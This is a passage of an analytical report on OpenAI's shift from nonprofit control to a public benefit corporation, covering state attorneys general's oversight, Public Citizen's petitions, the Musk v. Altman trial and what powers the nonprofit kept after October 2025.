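| Donors | Sue over their own gifts, if a court allowed it | Musk sued in 2024 |
| The public | Petition the attorneys general | Public Citizen wrote from January 2024 |

According to its May 2025 letter, OpenAI reported its 2019 change in structure to California's attorney general in an annual filing in November 2020. No public action followed the filing.

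Charity law is part of the explanation. A charity usually has to tell a regulator if it wants to dissolve or change its purposes, but not if it releases a product too early. The restructuring therefore gave the attorneys general a natural occasion to examine OpenAI, which the directors' month-to-month running of it did not. Delaware's review fits this pattern. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened it on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the planned conversion (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The turmoil of November 2023 had not led to any announced review.

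In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries were "all of humanity", and they had no right to sue. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing that under California law only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. OpenAI's directors were apparently its only members, so in practice only they or the attorney general could ask.

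Musk asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The office refused in April 2025 and said the tax questions were for the IRS. The IRS, the only agency responsible for the tax exemption, took no visible action.

This long inactivity partly supports the view that the safeguards were hollow, since directors who never hear from a regulator have less reason to fear one. But the attorneys general still had their legal power, and OpenAI had to take it seriously as soon as it wanted something they could block.

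### Public Citizen's case for dissolving the nonprofit

In January 2024, before OpenAI had announced any plan to restructure, Public Citizen (2024) put the hollow view into legal form. Its letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rests on four premises:

1. California law lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a charity that fails to carry out its purposes.
2. OpenAI's nonprofit had registered in California to do research for humanity's benefit, free of any need for financial return.
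3. In November 2023 its directors tried to supervise the business, and investors and employees with money at stake forced them to back down.
4. The for-profit therefore controlled the nonprofit, or the nonprofit had itself begun to pursue profit.

If an investigation confirmed this, Public Citizen wanted Bonta to dissolve the nonprofit and the for-profit's investors to pay the full value of OpenAI into one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety. The letter cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a health insurer. When it moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, the state made it give more than $3.2 billion to charitable health foundations.

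The fourth premise is the weakest. It rests a conclusion about lasting control on a single defeat, and the letter itself called OpenAI's new arrangements "not completely clear". The nonprofit's purposes are also hard to breach. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote its Delaware certificate, which commits it to developing and distributing AI technology that "will benefit the public". OpenAI could answer, as it did in its May 2025 letter, that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, many of them for free. A court would have had to decide that the founders meant a different sort of benefit.

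The proposed remedy, dissolving the nonprofit in exchange for money, makes sense only if nonprofit control was already worthless. It would have removed the one body with a legal duty to hold the business to its mission, and the public would have lost any force that control still had.

Public Citizen tried to fill this gap when reports of the conversion appeared in autumn 2024. In the group's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, Weissman valued the nonprofit's controlling interest at $30 billion or more by applying the 20% to 30% premium that buyers usually pay for control to OpenAI's reported valuation of $150 billion. He also proposed that OpenAI pay for an independent expert board that would report to Bonta and decide when the company had built AGI. Once it had, he saw a strong argument for transferring the technology to the State of California. At minimum, OpenAI would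 have to license it to the state and federal governments for free. The plan, which Weissman called unorthodox, would have had the state replace a nonprofit that he thought had failed.

His language grew stronger over time. In a later letter, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, he wrote that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. After the restructuring, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". If the two delays that Zico Kolter described at the trial came before the restructuring, they are some evidence against this claim.

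Neither attorney general sought to dissolve the nonprofit. Their agreements with OpenAI are based on the assumption that the nonprofit can still control the business, which Public Citizen denied.

### How OpenAI came to drop its plan

Opposition to ending nonprofit control began before OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024. On 29 November, Musk asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the conversion until his lawsuit was over. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. The Markup (2025) reports that Meta urged Bonta on 12 December to block the change. Meta argued that start-ups would learn from it to enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they began to make money. Meta and Musk both competed with OpenAI, so OpenAI could easily dismiss Meta's complaint as self-interested.

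In April 2025, more than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations told Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI had let its charitable assets be "diverted for private profit", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. They wanted him to stop the restructuring, value the assets and transfer them to independent charities. Not For Private Gain published a letter the same month asking for almost the reverse, that the nonprofit keep its control.

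On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. In an explanation quoted by Lawfare, OpenAI said it had heard from civic leaders and held "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two states.

In the letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers used the reversal against the petitioners, arguing that the petition attacked a restructuring nobody was planning. They also argued that the nonprofit had lost nothing in 2019 because it had received fair value for the assets it transferred. They rejected the comparison with health charities because those cases had relied on statutes written for health facilities.

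The attorneys general spent another five months on the revised plan. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. She wanted to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure it received fair treatment in money and access to technology.

### Whether the reversal shows that the duty had force

The attorneys general could obstruct OpenAI's plan only because the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to serve its charitable purposes. On this argument, that duty cannot have been empty, because it could be used to defeat a proposal backed by billions of dollars.

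The argument is strong on the central point, but the duty may not fully explain why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI had another reason, because the nonprofit's power to choose the PBC's directors protects Altman and his colleagues from unwelcome shareholders as well as protecting the mission. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. *Not For Private Gain* cites a *Financial Times* report from the same month that OpenAI was already considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could fend off a hostile takeover.

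OpenAI's funding deadline also strengthened the attorneys general. The company had to finish converting by the end of 2025 or risk losing some of its funding, and a lawsuit by either state could easily have continued past that date. OpenAI might therefore have settled even if its lawyers expected to win. This makes the reversal better evidence of the states' bargaining power than of how a court would have read the directors' duties.

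Critics make the more basic reply that the attorneys general protected the nonprofit's legal form and assets but did not address its conduct. The public record mostly supports them. Neither office published a finding on whether the directors had neglected the mission when OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o or failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised. An opinion article in CalMatters (2025) had urged both offices to review OpenAI's past compliance with California charity law, but the agreements the offices reached deal almost entirely with the future.

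The California Attorney General said in the memorandum that he relied solely on information and representations from OpenAI, and that he knew of no facts that contradicted them. This wording protects the state if OpenAI misled it. It also means the agreement should not be read as a finding that OpenAI had met its duties before 2025.

The attorneys general secured the committee's authority to halt a release and a promise to keep reducing the risks to teenagers, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that the conditions ignore conduct altogether. The attorneys general gave up the profit cap and the AGI exclusion, which had rested only on contract, but kept nonprofit control in a reduced form.

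The duty could therefore stop the directors from giving up control, but it was less able to make them use it. A board could have kept all its powers, never put the mission ahead of revenue, and given neither attorney general an obvious occasion to intervene.

### The conditions and the monitoring

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two agreements, California's memorandum and Delaware's Statement of No Objection, and most of them appear in both. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must:

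- make members of a nonprofit board committee available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC managers at least quarterly
- publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year
- give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California
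- pay for any experts the attorney general needs to review such a change

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy.

It is hard to say whether the attorneys general now have more oversight or less. Not For Private Gain noted that their legal reach shrank along with the nonprofit's control of the business. But they could choose whether to use their broader power, and they did little with it before 2024. They now have scheduled meetings and a list of specific promises to check, so the narrower power could easily lead to more supervision in practice.

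However, the notice rule follows the old pattern of covering changes to OpenAI's structure but not model releases, safety budgets or contracts with companies in which directors hold shares. To learn about those, the states depend on what OpenAI tells them at the meetings and on outside complaints.

California also had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The memorandum's opening clauses mention jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered promise is that OpenAI will keep both headquarters in California. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed that promise alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. Keeping a large employer is a reasonable goal for a state official, but it gave him a reason to settle that was unrelated to OpenAI's mission.

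The first public tests of the monitoring came in 2026. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported in May that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California groups, had asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which some directors held shares, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. The second question matters more for the agreement because Bonta had promised not to object on condition that OpenAI left out no material facts, so a serious omission could reopen the matter. In a press release that year, the Economic Security Project described a letter in which the coalition asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a check on whether the nonprofit's governance gave it real independence.

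Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither state had publicly taken OpenAI to court over the agreements by early December 2026.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit was the only attempt to have a court decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, filed the case in federal court in August 2024, with 26 claims. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves.

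Musk brought three of the claims on the nonprofit's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these derivative claims because a former donor and director lacked standing (the legal right to bring such a case). The remaining claims were about harm to Musk himself, and OpenAI argued that he lacked standing for those too. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) asserted that his gifts had never created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use them only for a stated purpose). Musk answered that OpenAI had solicited his donations and then misused them, and that a statute let a donor in that position sue. The two sides were still arguing the point during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

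Because of the rules on standing, a lawsuit alleging that a charity had been looted would, if successful, have taken most of the charity's wealth. In January 2026 Musk sought more than $100 billion, which by OpenAI's account the nonprofit would have paid to him personally. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he instead asked the court to return the gains to the nonprofit, remove Altman from its board, supervise OpenAI's future releases and fundraising, and undo the recapitalization. OpenAI objected that these were remedies for the nonprofit, which Musk had no right to represent. OpenAI was arguing its own side, but it identified a real difficulty, because someone who can sue only for his own losses is badly placed to repair a public institution.

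OpenAI's filing also quotes Musk's expert David Schizer, who said at his deposition that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but "earlier" restructurings. OpenAI used the remark to defend the recapitalization, but it equally supports the view that the damage was done before 2025. Schizer is a paid expert, however, and no court has adopted his opinion.

When the jury deliberated, the two remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The first question on the verdict form was whether he had sued in time. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the dispute was about when he knew, or should have known, of the harm he alleged. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit in 2019, and Musk to Microsoft's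 investment in 2023, which he said had completed the breach.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies. The Daily Journal reported that an hour before the verdict, Musk's damages expert had started to explain how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

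Both sides drew conclusions from the case that the jury had made no finding on. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "substantive" and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization". Musk wrote on X that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

The case does not settle whether the 2019 safeguards were already hollow before 2025, because the jurors found only that Musk had waited too long to sue. They did not decide whether his complaint was true. A critic might argue that a late suit implies an early breach, and therefore that the safeguards failed years before 2025, but this assumes that there was a breach. The verdict also does not clear OpenAI's directors of neglecting the mission, and it does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case.

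The trial put much evidence on the public record, including Microsoft's terms, the profit ceilings and sworn testimony from former directors, but it achieved little as enforcement. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are a poor substitute for public enforcement of nonprofit rules.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. An appeal would probably depend on when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. If he won, another court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

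## What the 2025 restructuring changed in the nonprofit's control

No court has decided whether OpenAI's directors neglected the mission under the 2019 structure, but the legal documents show much of what they could do before and after October 2025. On paper, the nonprofit lost the right to run the business, though it kept the right to choose the people who run it. That is a larger loss than we would expect if the restructuring had only formalized existing practice.

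### Control as a manager

Shareholders of an ordinary company have little direct power over it, even when they own most of it. They elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental changes such as mergers. In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

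Under the old structure, the nonprofit was the for-profit's manager, so its directors could make any decision for the company, such as canceling a contract or dropping a product, without persuading a second board. The mission-first clause required them to make those decisions for the mission.

OpenAI had not published the for-profit's full operating agreement when the campaign wrote its letter, so the exact management powers were unknown. But OpenAI's website described the for-profit as "fully controlled" by the nonprofit.

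### Appointing and removing directors

Since October 2025 a separate board has run the for-profit. The nonprofit holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint that board. According to Fried and Reiter, a single Class N share is enough to keep this right, so the nonprofit would still have it after selling most of its 26% stake. OpenAI says the nonprofit can also replace directors "at any time".

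Other shareholders can now remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on the current nine-member board. Investors had no such right under the old structure. According to The Fletcher School, investors in a business owned by a charity typically cannot elect directors, because people would see that as a conflict of interest.

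Accounts differ on whose shares count in the two-thirds vote required for removal. Fried and Reiter count only shares that the nonprofit does not hold, while Not For Private Gain describes a vote of all shareholders. If each share carries one vote, then at the October 2025 stakes removal requires the votes of about 49% of the company's shares on the first reading and 67% on the second. If the nonprofit voted against removal, the second reading would require votes from nine-tenths of the other shares, and Microsoft's 27% would be enough to block removal on either reading.

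Fried and Reiter think shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the nonprofit can immediately fill an empty seat with someone it likes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Shareholders cannot use it to install their own board, but it gives directors who want to stay a new reason not to anger them.

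### What the directors must consider

Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". On everything else, they balance the mission, shareholders' interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

Delaware law doesn't specify how directors must weigh the three interests. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two interests 40% each. A court would uphold an informed and disinterested decision as long as some person of sound judgment would approve it. This protects directors equally whether they sacrifice profit or choose it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* notes that a PBC's directors may put profit over purpose even when a nonprofit appointed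 them.

The power to replace directors only partly solves this problem. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their successors would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might feel bound to make the same choice. The campaign asked for a certificate that put the mission first in every decision, but the attorneys general obtained that rule only for safety and security.

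A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The agreements with the two states count everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but OpenAI has not said publicly what else it includes. Fried and Reiter expect the category to be wide, because many AI projects raise some safety question. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed that February.

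The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval for some decisions outside safety, namely to change the mission, sell or merge major assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create new shares that can elect directors. It must also give the nonprofit access to its research, models and employees. These rights let the nonprofit learn about the business and stop certain changes, but they don't let it give orders on ordinary matters.

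### Lobbying against a safety law

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill requiring outside experts to test powerful models before release. OpenAI's managers expect the tests to cost the company $500 million a year in delayed sales and want to campaign against the bill, but several directors think it would make AGI safer.

Under the old structure, the directors had to ask whether the campaign served the mission. The $500 million mattered only if OpenAI needed it to pursue the mission. If the directors concluded that the bill was good for humanity, they could order the managers to stop the campaign, and investors had agreed in writing that profit came second. The attorneys general could sue the directors if they let the campaign go ahead purely to protect revenue.

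Under the new structure, the PBC's directors would first have to decide whether lobbying is a safety and security issue. If it is, they must ignore the $500 million in lost sales. But the committee powers listed in the agreements concern developing and releasing models, and Not For Private Gain expresses regret that the mission-only duty does not explicitly cover lobbying. If the directors treat the campaign as ordinary business, they may consider the shareholders' interest in those sales and approve it.

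The PBC's directors could also reject it, since the law leaves the balance to them. The nonprofit could not order them to reject it. It could threaten to replace them, but nearly all the nonprofit's own directors sit on the PBC's board and would be voting on their own removal. The attorneys general would have to argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duty by keeping PBC directors who undermined the mission, which would take longer and be less certain to succeed than challenging the decision itself.

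The old duty did not rule out such lobbying. In August 2024, with the mission-first clause in force, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. A board could sincerely believe that, or use it to cover a commercial motive, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The two structures therefore differ less in practice than in law. But directors who wanted to refuse to lobby this way had a stronger position before the restructuring, because shareholders' losses did not count as a reason against refusing.

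### The six safeguards after October 2025

| Safeguard | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Narrowed | Appointing directors, vetoing some changes, approving safety and security decisions |
| Mission-first duty | Narrowed | Applies to safety and security only |
| Profit cap | Dropped | The nonprofit has shares and a warrant instead |
| Limits on directors' financial interests | Narrowed | A broader test of independence for most directors, but no published limit on shareholdings or automatic voting ban |
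| AGI exclusion | Dropped | No separate right to govern AGI |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Kept | Still in the Charter, which the PBC adopted as its principles |

The stop-and-assist commitment kept its wording but lost some legal support. The old operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above profit. The PBC's certificate does not contain the commitment, and Not For Private Gain says the commitment could legally bind the company only if it did. However, the attorneys general made the PBC adopt the Charter, which a lawyer in Delaware's office called "one of the key concessions that we got".

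### A downgrade or a copy

Not For Private Gain calls the nonprofit's new position "a significant downgrade" from management-level control. The campaign still preferred this to the December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit only a minority shareholder's powers. In its first open letter, it had argued that control was so central to the nonprofit's purpose that the directors had no legal authority to give it up. By that standard, any reduction needed a strong justification, which the campaign did not think OpenAI had provided.

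Fried and Reiter conclude that the new structure "largely replicates" the old. The same self-appointed directors are still in charge, and investors still cannot choose their replacements. The main change is that these directors now owe duties to a company with shareholders, but Fried and Reiter think those duties are too loose to protect anyone's investment. The nonprofit might also owe the PBC's investors a duty when it uses a veto, but that duty would be just as loose.

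The two assessments conflict less than they appear to because they address different questions. Fried and Reiter ask whether directors may still sacrifice profit, which is what an investor would want to know, and the answer is yes. Not For Private Gain asks whether directors must still put the mission first, and they no longer have to, except on safety and security. The restructuring therefore gives investors little protection against another board like that of November 2023, and it removes some of the public's protection against a timid board.

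Not For Private Gain raises the more useful question for judging whether the 2019 safeguards were hollow, because their critics complained that directors did too little. Fried and Reiter partly accept this. They doubt that the present board will sacrifice profit in the near future, since its members were presumably chosen to behave differently from their predecessors, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. None of these reasons comes from the 2025 documents, so if Fried and Reiter are right, the board would probably have been just as reluctant to confront the business under the old structure.

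### Whether structure matters at all

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that legal form makes much difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), her report for the AI Now Institute, compares the legal structures of three companies. Google is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has moved from charity to capped-profit company to PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust that helps choose its board. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but in her view all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

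She attributes this to the cost of AI. In the first nine months of 2026, even Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company that keeps needing outside money has to satisfy the people who supply it, whatever the terms of its certificate.

If Lévesque is right, the 2019 safeguards did little and the public lost little when OpenAI weakened them. But comparing companies in the same market cannot show what OpenAI would have done without its safeguards. It might have behaved worse and still looked much like its competitors. The word "any" is also too strong, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 at some commercial cost, although it had reasons for caution besides the mission.

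Two other legal scholars, Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray, argue that OpenAI's original purpose has been "hollowed out" as it moved from charity to capped-profit company to PBC, according to the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). On their account, the 2025 conversion was the latest step in a process that began years earlier. That fits the record better than a single break does, but it also means that some of the original purpose was still left to lose in 2025.

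### OpenAI's claim that nothing changed

OpenAI has consistently described the restructuring as a continuation of the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit and would continue to, and Altman told employees, "That will not change." Board chair Bret Taylor called the revised plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. In September, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) of the nonprofit "holding the authority that guides our future". When the deal closed in October, he wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control".

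These statements are accurate about who is in charge, but they leave out how the nonprofit's powers changed. In its May announcement, OpenAI described a PBC as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". The mission-first clause had not required the company to consider shareholders' interests.

Defending the restructuring on the ground that the old safeguards were a fiction also contradicts OpenAI's account. If the nonprofit's control was empty before October 2025 and did not change, it is empty now, and Taylor was wrong to call the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". If the control is real now because it carried over from the old structure, it was real before, and OpenAI has to explain why narrowing it was good for the mission.

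Critics such as Public Citizen can consistently say that the nonprofit's control was illusory both before and after 2025. But they cannot also count the loss of that control as a serious harm of the restructuring, except that a later, braver board might have revived the old powers. That possibility had some value because any new directors would have inherited those powers with the office.

### The nonprofit's first year

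The nonprofit used its power to appoint PBC directors twice in the first year, adding the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, noted that they brought Wall Street experience as OpenAI considered a stock market listing in 2027. Both got a vote on how the business is run, but Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined in September, got a vote only in the body that supervises it.

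An ordinary company could have made the same two appointments, since any company preparing to sell shares has good reason to want bankers on its board, though these two may prove independent-minded. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". There is no public sign that the nonprofit has removed a PBC director or refused a change that needs its approval.

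The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found that it still had no chief executive in early September. The people it announced were mainly there to give money away. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads its work on AI resilience (protection against the risks of AI), and Jacob Trefethen leads its health grants.

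The nonprofit's grants have grown from a very low base. Newsday reported that it had $23 million in assets in 2023. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain noted that $1 billion was less than 1% of the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion in wealth, while a private foundation must pay out 5%, or about $10 billion. The nonprofit has also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without a timetable. Much of its wealth is in shares that it cannot easily sell before the company goes public, which may partly explain the delay.

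The nonprofit's grants can show whether it acts independently of the company, though they are a separate matter from control. In June 2026 the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with corporate money. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the nonprofit was paying for something the PBC would otherwise have bought for itself. It raised a similar question about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, because OpenAI had not said whether its part would come out of the nonprofit's shares. If the nonprofit agreed to that, it would be using charitable assets to pay for a deal that mostly helped the company.

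### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided on the timing. A listing would not in itself end the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares. OpenAI could weaken it only with the nonprofit's written consent and advance notice to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's contractual powers over safety, will survive.

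A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue. While the PBC is private, only holders of at least 2% of its shares can sue over how directors balance profit and mission. At the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a listed company, Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million. Many more funds could then threaten a lawsuit, whether they wanted more profit or more attention to the mission. They would probably lose, since the legal standard is lenient toward directors, but directors may still prefer to avoid a lawsuit.

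Fried and Reiter compared OpenAI with two listed companies controlled by charitable bodies, the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, and found no reassurance for OpenAI's investors. Those charities need their companies to make money so that they can support a school or medical research. OpenAI's nonprofit also gains from profit, but its mission could require it to stop a lucrative product. A daily share price would immediately show the cost of such a decision, including the loss to the nonprofit's own grant fund.

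### Why the first year says little about the years before

The nonprofit's directors now have narrower powers and, on most questions, a duty to consider shareholders, so its quiet first year after the restructuring doesn't prove that it had never controlled much. The new rules may explain any commercial decision the directors let stand in 2026. If they intervene, they may be responding to the attorneys general, who now meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, or to the security incidents of that summer.

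Most of the directors who dismissed Altman left in 2023, so the present board's conduct is especially poor evidence of how they behaved. It is somewhat better evidence about the board of 2024 and 2025, because many of the present directors served then. But that board was negotiating with two states over its own future, and may have behaved differently from one that had already settled.

The Safety and Security Committee's powers are the one area where the restructuring wrote down an existing arrangement. The two agreements describe these powers as "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, and an unpublished board document from September 2024 apparently sets them out. The restructuring also made the arrangement harder to abandon. The nonprofit's board could previously have changed the committee's powers on its own, but OpenAI has now promised two attorneys general that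 it will keep them.
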